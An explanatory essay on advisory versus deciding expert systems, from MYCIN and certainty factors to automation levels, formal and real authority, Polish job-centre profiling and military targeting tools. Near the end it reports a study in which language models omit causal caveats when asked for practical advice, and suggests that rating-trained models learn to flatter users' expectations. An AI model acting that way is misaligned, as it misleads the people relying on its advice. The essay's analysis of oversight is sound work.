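# Decision Support and Decision Making by Expert Systems: Relying on Advice One Cannot Judge

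## What separates a system that advises from one that decides?

An expert system is a computer program that gives answers normally requiring a human specialist. The first such programs, in the 1970s, used if-then rules that programmers had compiled from long conversations with specialists. The term also fits models that learn from data, which now do the same job. When an expert system is used as a decision support system, it gives a person information, options or a recommendation, and the person chooses. When it is used as a decision-making system, its output takes effect without anyone choosing in the individual case.

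Suppose a hospital patient has an infection caused by *Bacteroides*, a genus of bacteria. One program lists three antibiotics on the doctor's screen (clindamycin, chloramphenicol and erythromycin, in that order), and the doctor picks one. Another program, using the same medical knowledge, sends an order for clindamycin straight to the pharmacy. The first program advises and the second decides, but if the doctor knows little about these drugs and always picks the first one listed, the patient gets clindamycin either way. The doctor changes the outcome only if he or she sometimes picks another drug, and improves it only if this tends to happen when clindamycin is the wrong choice.

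The doctor here is the user, the person who receives the advice and has to decide. The patient is the person who lives with the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own rash is both. Reliance means acting on a system's advice. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so a doctor can distrust a program and still follow it because the ward is busy. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestions, or to miss what the system fails to flag, instead of weighing the other evidence. A doctor with this bias might order the clindamycin a program suggests although the chart records a bad reaction to it, or might never open the chart because no warning appeared.

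The user needs discrimination, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Suppose a program is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor accepts 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The doctor accepts 90% of both good and bad advice, so accepting 90% of the recommendations at random would have worked as well. The doctor's ten refusals therefore don't show effective supervision, and eight of them rejected correct advice. This doctor has formal authority, the right to decide, but very little real authority, which is effective control over what happens.

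There are two obvious ways to reduce the risk of relying on advice one cannot judge. The first is independent review, in which the user checks the basis of a recommendation well enough not to depend mainly on the recommendation itself. Some legal definitions depend on whether the user can do this. The second is abstention, in which the system declines to give advice on cases it is likely to get wrong.

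### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

The antibiotics example comes from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating severe infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains the problem these doctors faced. A doctor has to judge whether an infection needs treatment, work out which organism is causing it, list the drugs that might work, and choose the best one for the patient. The laboratory usually needs a day or two to identify an organism for certain, and a very sick patient can't wait that long. MYCIN was meant to stand in when no infectious disease specialist was available, so from the start its intended users were people who lacked the knowledge it contained.

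The program had two main parts. The knowledge base held the medical rules, and the inference engine, which contained no medical knowledge, applied them to a patient. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several of the 200 or so original rules. RULE060 applies when the organism is *Bacteroides* and lists five drugs, each with a weight: clindamycin 0.99, chloramphenicol 0.99, erythromycin 0.57, tetracycline 0.28 and carbenicillin 0.27.

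MYCIN mostly worked backwards from its goal, which is called backward chaining. To use RULE060, the engine has to establish that the organism is *Bacteroides*, so it searches for rules that conclude what the organism is. Lecture slides from MIT reproduce one: if the organism is gram-negative (based on a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it is *Bacteroides*. The stain, shape and oxygen requirement are laboratory findings, so the program prompts the doctor for them, and the answers pass back up the chain of rules to the list of drugs.

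Other rules then shorten the list. RULE145 excludes five drugs, including clindamycin and erythromycin, if the patient has meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. Of the three drugs in the opening example, only chloramphenicol would remain. A doctor who did not know about this restriction could not tell whether the shorter list was better, and would not notice if RULE145 were missing from the program.

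The weights are certainty factors. A certainty factor runs from −1 to +1 and expresses how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. Heckerman (2016), in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates the arithmetic with Sherlock Holmes, who hears by telephone that his burglar alarm is ringing. Dr Watson's call counts for 0.5, because Watson likes practical jokes, and a call from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons counts for 0.9. When two rules support the same conclusion, the combined factor is their sum minus their product:

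0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

When one conclusion serves as evidence for the next, the factors multiply. If the two calls together support an alarm at 0.95, and an alarm supports burglary at 0.99, then the calls support burglary at 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94.

A certainty factor is not a probability, though it looks like one. Heckerman shows that it can stand for a likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For supporting evidence, the factor equals (λ − 1)/λ. Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 2 and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 to a λ of 10. Multiplying these gives 20, which converts back to 0.95, the formula's result. The 0.7 for *Bacteroides* multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If the chance of *Bacteroides* was 10% beforehand, it is now about 27%, and a doctor who took the 0.7 for a 70% chance would greatly overestimate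 it.

The translation also exposes an assumption, because multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Heckerman's counterexample is news coverage of the Chernobyl disaster. If radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands dead all come from one source, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single report, but certainty factors count each one in full.

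This probably didn't hurt MYCIN much. Its builders argue in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the weights only had to gather a group of likely organisms, since the program then looked for drugs that covered the whole group. That defence would not apply to a program that had to name the single most likely cause.

### The test against specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports Stanford's test of the quality of the program's advice. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment that the patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription for each case.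 Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written which or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, either equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative. They accepted between 42.5% and 62.5% of each faculty member's prescriptions, with a mean of 55.5% across the five, and 30% of the student's. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism in the ten cases, while the human prescribers failed to cover a treatable organism seven times in total.

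Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are few, and MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. It is fair to say that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, but calling it better would overstate the result. Outside experts rejected well over a third of what even the best-rated Stanford specialist prescribed. In one case, four of the outside experts chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. If experts at this level disagree about which advice is acceptable, a ward doctor with far less training has little to check it against.

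The study also tested MYCIN alone. No doctor used its advice to treat a patient, so the 65% doesn't measure how well a doctor and MYCIN would have performed together.

Nobody found out, because MYCIN never entered routine use. Its builders had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and by late 1978 they had stopped developing it. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives mostly mundane reasons. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take 30 to 60 minutes when the machine was busy. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, and funding to extend the medical knowledge was hard to find. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of the knowledge base obsolete.

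A more basic obstacle than logistics was that most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, and the builders doubted that such doctors would seek advice. Yet the builders had good evidence that doctors needed help. In a study they cite, a panel reviewed the treatment of 340 hospital patients on antibiotics and judged 13% of the decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. Never seeking advice is the most complete form of underreliance, and it may well have the same root as overreliance, because someone who can't tell a poor prescription from a good one won't notice their own poor ones either.

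The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and did reach a clinic, where it was in limited use from May 1981. It took five to seven minutes to use, replaced a form the doctors had filled in by hand, and let them change the treatment it recommended.

### Decision support and the complaint about oracles

Decision support systems grew out of research on how organisations decide and out of the information systems that companies built for their managers, and they became a research field of their own in the mid-1970s. They dealt with problems that nobody could write down completely in advance, such as whether a firm can afford to bid low on a contract when its costs and its competitors keep changing. A program could retrieve the figures and model what would follow from each price, but a person then had to add whatever the model left out.

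MYCIN needed nearly the opposite kind of problem. *Major Lessons from This Work* says MYCIN's method fits problems where the possible answers form a fixed list, the data are a single snapshot, and a limited vocabulary is enough to describe any case. A program could in principle solve such a closed problem on its own, but an open problem needs a person because part of the problem exists only in that person's head.

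The separation did not last once companies wanted their own expert systems. *Expert Systems in management and administration* (1992) argues, with examples that include production control and crime pattern analysis, that the closed-world picture usually fails in such settings. Expertise there involves much negotiation, and the resulting programs look much more like decision support than like a machine that dictates answers. Whitley (1990), in *Expert systems*, had similarly complained that builders concentrated on getting the answer, while the people with the problem often cared more about how to get there, and wanted to consider circumstances that the rules did not mention or look for alternatives when the answer was undesirable. He proposed treating the expert system as a tool to be used by whoever owns the problem. The risk is that the owner may reject a correct answer because it is undesirable.

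In medicine, the best-known version of the complaint came from Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on diagnostic programs at the University of Pittsburgh. *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, their 1990 article, attacked programs in which the doctor enters the findings from a case they cannot solve and waits passively for the diagnosis. They objected that this wastes what the doctor can contribute. They argued that because the doctor has seen the patient and can never pass everything on to a program, the program should be an aid that the doctor steers, using the strengths of both.

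MYCIN fits the description rather well. Because it used backward chaining, the program controlled the conversation, and a doctor who had spotted the crucial fact could not enter it until the program asked for it. Its builders saw this as an irritation more than a flaw, because MYCIN would eventually ask about everything its rules treated as relevant. That defence depends on the rules covering everything that matters. In 1975 the program described a patient and the infection through 65 attributes, and Shortliffe himself called it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything of clinical relevance.

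Still, the objection shows only that the doctor can add knowledge of the patient, not that the doctor can judge what the program adds. A doctor who knows that the patient is allergic to a drug can correctly overrule a recommendation to use it. The same doctor may have no view on whether erythromycin deserves 0.57 or 0.28. Letting the doctor decide therefore helps with mistakes about the patient but does little for mistakes about infectious disease, the subject on which the doctor needed advice.

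### One domain, two roles

Few researchers have directly compared expert systems that advise with those that decide. Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000), in *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels*, did so by reviewing many years of commercial experience with systems that supported or replaced a decision maker at three levels of an organisation: operational (day-to-day running), tactical (the medium term) and strategic (overall direction). They also ran a pilot experiment, for which they developed expert systems to fill both roles in the same domain.

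Systems that replaced the decision maker were effective for operational and tactical decisions but had limitations at the strategic level. This is roughly what one would expect from the distinction between closed and open problems, since routine decisions are the ones people can specify in advance. Systems that supported the decision maker could lead to better decisions, but that depended on what users did with the advice.

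Many users expected the advisory system to save them time, but in the experiments it didn't, whereas the replacement system did make decision making more efficient. This was a pilot study, so the finding is tentative. A likely explanation is that users of an advisory system have to think about the recommendation as well as the problem. The only quick way to get that time back is to skip one or the other, which pushes busy users towards treating the system as one that decides.

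Edwards and colleagues also found that the two roles need different knowledge bases, which suggests that the opening example is too simple in using the same knowledge whether the output goes to a screen or a pharmacy. This may be because a program that acts alone must contain the exceptions a person would otherwise catch, while one that advises must contain what the person needs to weigh the advice.

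### Levels and stages of automation

Advising and deciding are the ends of a range that engineers had divided into levels well before the oracle debate. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Later writers usually give the scale in this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
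|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human |
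| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the human |

The screen with three antibiotics is at level 3. The program that sends orders to the pharmacy is at level 7 or above, depending on what it reports afterwards. MYCIN mostly operated at level 4. In the sample consultation on the MIT slides, it prescribes gentamicin and chloramphenicol, with doses, and then offers to show the next choice of therapy, which the doctor declines. Decision support ends at level 5 and decision making begins at level 6. A level 5 system acts only after a person approves, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead unless someone objects, so a doctor who is away is treated as having approved the prescription.

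One number is too coarse to describe most real systems, because a program can do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. MYCIN acquired almost nothing by itself, since the doctor typed everything in. It did nearly all of the analysis, proposed a decision, and carried out nothing.

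Both schemes record what the machine does and what the person is in a position to do, but not whether the person can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. A level 4 system whose user accepts every suggestion will produce the same prescriptions as a level 10 system with the same rules.

A 2026 chatbot asked for medical advice has much the same profile as MYCIN, except that it can often search for information as well as wait for the user to type it. Its level depends largely on how the question is worded. Asking which antibiotics doctors use for an infected tooth produces a list, at level 2 or 3, while asking which one to take produces a suggestion, at level 4. As long as the chatbot only produces text, it goes no higher than level 4, and the user alone carries out the last stage.

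An agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser, an email account or a company's files, and it can cover all four stages. If it asks for confirmation before each step, it works at level 5. If it completes the task and then reports, it works at level 7. An agent often works at more than one level within the same assignment. For example, an agent arranging a business trip may ask before it pays for a flight, but only after rejecting forty others without mentioning them. The payment is then at level 5 and the rejections are at level 8 or 9, so the traveller can choose only from the flights the agent did not reject.

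## When does a recommendation become the decision?

A recommendation becomes the decision when the person entitled to refuse it has no better way of choosing. Economists have studied this inside companies, where managers approve proposals that their staff understand far better than they do. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model in which one person can have the right to decide (formal authority) while another effectively controls the decision (real authority), even though everyone behaves rationally.

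### Why an uninformed boss says yes

In the model, a principal holds formal authority and an agent advises her. The possible projects look identical to anyone who has not investigated them, and at least one is bad enough that the principal would rather do nothing than pick blindly. She investigates and has a probability E of learning what every project is worth. The agent also investigates and succeeds with probability e.

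If the principal is informed, she picks the best project for her, which is worth B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes the project that suits him best, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α measures how well their interests match, and equals 1 when they want the same thing. An uninformed principal approves the proposal, because her only alternatives are a blind guess and nothing at all. Before the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is:

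E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Suppose the principal is a doctor, the adviser is a prescribing program, and the best treatment is worth 100. The doctor can work out the best treatment for 20% of patients, and the program produces a recommendation for 90%. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the recommended option is also the principal's best one, and any other recommendation is worth nothing to her. If α is 0.8, a recommendation is worth 80 on average. The doctor's expected benefit per patient is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 80 = 77.6, compared with 20 without the program.

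So the doctor is right to defer. But out of 1,000 patients, 720 get whatever the program recommends because the doctor cannot judge it. Of the program's 900 recommendations, 180 are wrong. The doctor catches 36 of those and approves the other 144. The doctor signs every prescription, but whoever wrote the program's rules has the real authority over most of them.

In the model, the agent knows the truth but proposes something else because it benefits him. A program can also make mistakes, so α in this example covers both mistakes and conflicts of interest. A conflict could arise, for instance, if a hospital commissions the program to save money on drugs.

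Deferring is rational when the recommended option is better, on average, than anything the user could do without it. Whether it is depends heavily on how much harm the errors do. If the advice is right 80% of the time, the right treatment does good worth 100, and a wrong one does harm worth h, then blind approval beats doing nothing only if 0.8 × 100 is greater than 0.2 × h, so h must be below 400. An 80% success rate may justify following advice on a skin cream but not on a drug that could kill the patient. Aghion and Tirole mention a partial remedy for cases where the principal can verify what the agent tells her. Even if she cannot rank the projects, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one.

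The model also predicts that people will check good advisers less. In the example, the doctor gains 100 by knowing the best treatment and 72 on average by relying on the program, so knowing is worth an extra 28. If the program improves until it always makes a recommendation and is right 95% of the time, knowing is worth only 5 more. A sensible doctor with other things to do will then investigate less often, and will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. (Whether the doctor's review makes the results more accurate at all is a separate calculation.)

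### Control over what the user sees

In the model, the agent reports only the payoffs he wants the principal to know. He gains by helping her investigate only if her favourite project would give him more, on average, than her uninformed approval would. For example, if a travel site would earn 30% as much commission on the traveller's favourite flight as on the most profitable one, and it can identify the most profitable flight 90% of the time, it does better when flights are hard to compare.

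A shortlist can take control away from the user even without a conflict of interest. If the best option makes the list in 70% of cases, even a user who chooses perfectly from the list gets the best option at most 70% of the time. The user can't easily tell when the best option is missing, because the rejected options aren't shown.

Ranking matters most to users who can't compare the options, like a doctor who always picks the first antibiotic listed. A single recommendation narrows the choice further, to accepting or rejecting it. A user who rejects it has to find an alternative without help, which is hard for someone who needed the advice.

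### Caseload and deadlines

A principal with several agents has limited attention for investigating their proposals, so she learns less about each proposal as the number grows. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer can spend 12 minutes on each of 40 cases, or 72 seconds on each of 400.

Aghion and Tirole find that companies should overload their managers to some degree. A manager with too much to supervise can't interfere everywhere, so staff expect their proposals to go through and put more effort into them. This benefit disappears when the adviser is a program, because a program doesn't put more effort into its recommendations when nobody overrules them. An organisation that gives one reviewer 400 automated recommendations a day loses control and gains only speed and lower staff costs.

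Deadlines have a similar effect. Suppose a project produces a steady benefit from the moment it starts until a fixed end date. The manager has a 10% chance of discovering the best project in each hour of checking, and the agent's proposal is worth 80% as much on average. If she checks for one more hour, she loses 0.8 of an hour's full benefit, but she might gain the missing 20% for all the time that remains. With R hours left, her expected gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × R, which is greater than 0.8 only if R is above 40. So if she has 100 hours, she should check for up to 60 and then approve the agent's proposal if she hasn't found the best project. If she has 40 hours or fewer, she should approve the proposal immediately.

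This simplifies Aghion and Tirole's formula, which also discounts future benefits, but they too conclude that the more urgent the decision, the more likely the principal is to approve a proposal without examining it properly. They add that an agent with a self-serving proposal might therefore submit it late.

### The cost of saying no

Some users know enough to object to a recommendation but find it safer not to. Suppose an office requires clerks to explain in writing why they overruled a program, but requires no explanation when they follow it. A clerk is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong. If both possible mistakes do equal harm, the clerk should overrule the program. But overruling takes twenty minutes of paperwork and carries a 30% chance of a mistake that the clerk will be blamed for. If the clerk follows the recommendation and it is wrong, the program will be blamed instead.

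Requiring clerks to give written reasons when they overrule the program discourages arbitrary treatment and helps managers see where the program fails. But clerks don't have to give reasons when they accept its recommendation. They will therefore overrule it only when they are nearly certain it is wrong, and people who rely on someone else's expertise are seldom that certain.

### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

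Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, a clerk interviewed the person at a computer, and the program scored each piece of data from 0 to 8. The total determined the profile, which in turn determined what help the person could apply for. The interview already limited the clerk's influence. The legal researcher Jędrzej Niklas notes that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset answers, so the clerk had to fit each person's situation into one of them.

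The program put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a report on which Niklas based his article. The usual explanations are that clerks were short of time, worried about how their supervisors would react, and believed the result was objective.

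Policymakers had encouraged that last belief. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how they justified the program by contrasting its "objective" numbers with the "subjective" assessments of front-line officials. A clerk who changed a profile was therefore overriding those numbers with the kind of judgement the government had criticised.

Staff accept 99% of the program's results, but probably not mainly because they believe in it. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Lack of time and the burden of disagreeing fit this evidence better.

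The clerks' acceptance of the profiles also does not show that the profiles were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether the statistical model was sound or the data reliable, because access to such algorithms is restricted. If clerks hardly ever changed a profile, the people who wrote the questions and set the scores effectively decided who got help. A research project description from NCN, Poland's National Science Centre, identifies this risk that decision-making power will shift to system analysts and software designers. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have determined what data the program used.

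### Military systems that recommend targets

The public argument about military targeting is hard to settle because the two sides mostly describe different things. Armed forces describe who must approve a strike, while critics describe how long approval takes and how much information the approver can see.

Israeli military intelligence has used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), one source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure that the target was male. The source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". If that is accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not the error that matters most here, a man wrongly marked as a militant.

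The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. It describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence. A second tool, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to investigate. The analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. As described, this procedure provides independent review, but officers could still rush through it. The statement gives no review times, so it doesn't directly contradict the 20-second figure.

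The IDF has also described these tools in grander terms. Ismailovic (2025), in *Algorithmic targeting*, quotes a senior Israeli intelligence officer who called artificial intelligence "a key component and power multiplier" in the 2021 fighting in Gaza. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says that nobody can verify the competing claims without access to the systems, but that the number of targets struck is a reason to doubt that people analysed each one thoroughly. It says the reported haste probably came from a mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts.

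In the United States, the argument is about Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Maven now covers much of the process from detecting a target to striking it, and presents commanders with options. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran in 2026, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. In the same statement, reported by DefenseScoop, he said that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, said AI is meant to enhance operators' judgement, not replace it. It also reports a warning from the head of the command, Admiral Frank Bradley, that troops must be very careful about how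 they use AI to deliver lethal force.

The critics' most specific evidence comes from the reporter Katrina Manson, whose findings appear in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). She says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. An initially sceptical army targeter told her he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

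A high number of approvals does not prove that approval is a formality. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the Iran campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Reviewing 500 targets for ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, or about ten people working eight-hour shifts, which a large military can easily provide. Reviewing 5,000 candidates for ten minutes each would take more than a hundred people. Careful review is therefore more plausible at the final approval than at the earlier stage, where someone or something reduces thousands of candidates to hundreds.

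That earlier stage can matter more than the approval. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A human made the final decision, as the armed forces promise, but that decision arose only because Maven had detected the vehicle.

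A target list can also contain mistakes that AI did not cause. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (March 2026) found no confirmation that AI had played a part in the bombing of a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* summarises a Financial Times report in which a former US defence official said the school may have been on target lists for years. An approver who checked only that the target was on the list would have missed the mistake.

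### Measuring who decides

In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a credit score had become the decision. An obvious measure for such judgments is the override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, but warn that agents stop proposing what they expect the principal to refuse. Similarly, software developers can remove the recommendations that users keep rejecting, and the override rate then falls because users have influenced the program.

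A low rate is ambiguous even when the program never changes. The doctor in the earlier example overrides 36 of 900 recommendations, or 4%. Two very different doctors would have the same rate:

| Out of 900 recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who can judge one case in five | 180 | 36 | 36 | 144 |
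| Doctor who can judge every case, using a better program | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Doctor who refuses 4% at random | 180 | 36 | about 7 | about 173 |

The doctor in the second row is in full control, and the doctor in the third row has no effect on the decisions. The problem with the doctor in the first row is harder to spot because all of this doctor's overrides are correct. Auditors who looked only at overrides would give a perfect score to someone who misses four errors out of five, so they also need to examine a sample of the recommendations that users approved.

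Short review times are easier to interpret than long ones. If reading the evidence takes 10 minutes and the typical approval takes 20 seconds, the reviewer isn't reading the evidence. But someone can study a file for an hour without having the knowledge to assess it. Comparing times across cases also helps, because a reviewer who spends as long on routine cases as on difficult ones probably isn't telling them apart.

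Aghion and Tirole also propose looking at who gets lobbied in an organisation. If companies that want a favourable result stop lobbying the officials who sign and start lobbying the people who set the scores, they have presumably worked out that those people have the real authority.

An organisation can tell whether overrides correct errors only if it later learns which recommendations were wrong. A job centre can't learn this by waiting, because it sees what happens to a person under the profile they received but never under the other two. Armies can investigate whom a strike killed, but RUSI found no indication that the IDF was trying to learn from its strikes, and it relays +972's claim that the IDF had stopped assessing the damage from strikes on junior militants. The Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran.

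## Can people judge advice they could not have produced themselves?

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Users of expert systems are often in that position, because they consult them about things they don't know. They can judge some advice by seeing whether it works. Otherwise they have to judge the adviser, and even a good adviser is sometimes wrong.

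### Why it can be rational to defer

Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that people can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it themselves. Suppose a patient believes that an irregular heartbeat is harmless because a cardiologist said so. The patient hasn't done the tests and might not understand the results, but has evidence that the cardiologist trained for years and examined the recording. In Hardwig's terms, the patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons.

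His main argument is that nobody has the time or talent to check everything they believe, and that people who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than the experts'. He even says that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and then make their own diagnosis. If relying on others were irrational, people would also become less rational as their society learned more, which seems absurd.

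Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who had isolated 47 events of interest from millions of pictures. Many of them would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

The patient's evidence about the cardiologist is the weak point. Hardwig admits that a layperson who asks the right questions will spot only the more obvious quacks, and that confirming a suspicion about a doctor generally takes a doctor's knowledge. The patient can ask a second doctor, but then depends on that one too. A layperson may still refuse to defer if the expert seems to be lying, to have a stake in the outcome or to be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

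This defence of deferring applies only partly to expert systems. A doctor who knew how outside specialists had rated MYCIN's prescriptions had a good reason to follow its advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about an infected tooth usually has no comparable evidence. Hardwig's patient can also assume that the cardiologist looked at the recording, whereas a language model can produce a confident-sounding answer without looking anything up.

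### Five kinds of evidence about an adviser

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) replies that a novice's trust need not be blind. He lists five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

A novice can't judge most of the premises in an expert's argument, but can notice when one of two debating experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of expertise, and warns that quick, polished replies may only show good coaching. The sign is very weak for a language model, because the model can reply immediately to nearly every objection and writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right.

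A careful adviser also points out what the evidence can't support. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a statistical relationship that did not establish a cause. When he framed the question academically, the models held back from a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of their responses. When he asked for practical advice about the same figures, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. Asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored this caution in at least 71.4% of cases.

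So the models could produce the warning but usually left it out when someone wanted advice. The follow-up question looks like an easy remedy, but it might also make the models back away from sound causal claims. The experiment couldn't test this because the evidence in all six scenarios was too weak to support a causal claim.

Agreement between experts, like agreement between the news reports about Chernobyl, counts for less if it all comes from one source. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one. The expert's endorsement then raises a novice's confidence in a claim from 50% to 80%. Endorsement by a second, equally reliable expert who works independently raises it to 94%, while endorsement by one who only repeats the first leaves it at 80%. Goldman shows that even a second expert who sometimes disagrees with the first adds nothing if they are as likely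 to agree when the first is wrong as when the first is right.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that this principle does not hold in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even if Goldman is right, the principle is hard to apply. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that good scientists constantly rely on each other, and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much.

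Language models may be far from independent of one another, because companies train them on much of the same text and by similar methods. In Okumura's experiment, all four models stopped giving cautious answers when he asked for advice. A manager who consulted all four would often have got the same answer from each, because of how the manager phrased the question. Disagreement is easier to interpret, since two models that contradict each other can't both be right.

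Credentials show that qualified people examined an expert and were satisfied. Language models can pass professional exams too, but a pass may mean less. Examiners can ask a medical student about only a small part of medicine because they know from experience that students who answer those questions correctly usually know the ordinary things the exam leaves out. Nobody can assume the same of a language model.

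A novice can often find out about an expert's interests without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A language model earns no fees, but the company that sells it wants users to come back. Okumura cites research suggesting that people would rather have an answer that matches their expectations than an accurate one, and that models trained on people's ratings may pick up this preference. If several companies train their models this way, comparing the models' answers won't expose the bias.

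Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may be obvious to everyone later. Few people can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether there is one. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of cases, far more than they could put to a doctor. However, companies replace their models so often that the record may describe an earlier version. Users' own experience comes mainly from questions whose answers they could check, so someone who has found a chatbot reliable on recipes and spelling has learned little about its tax advice.

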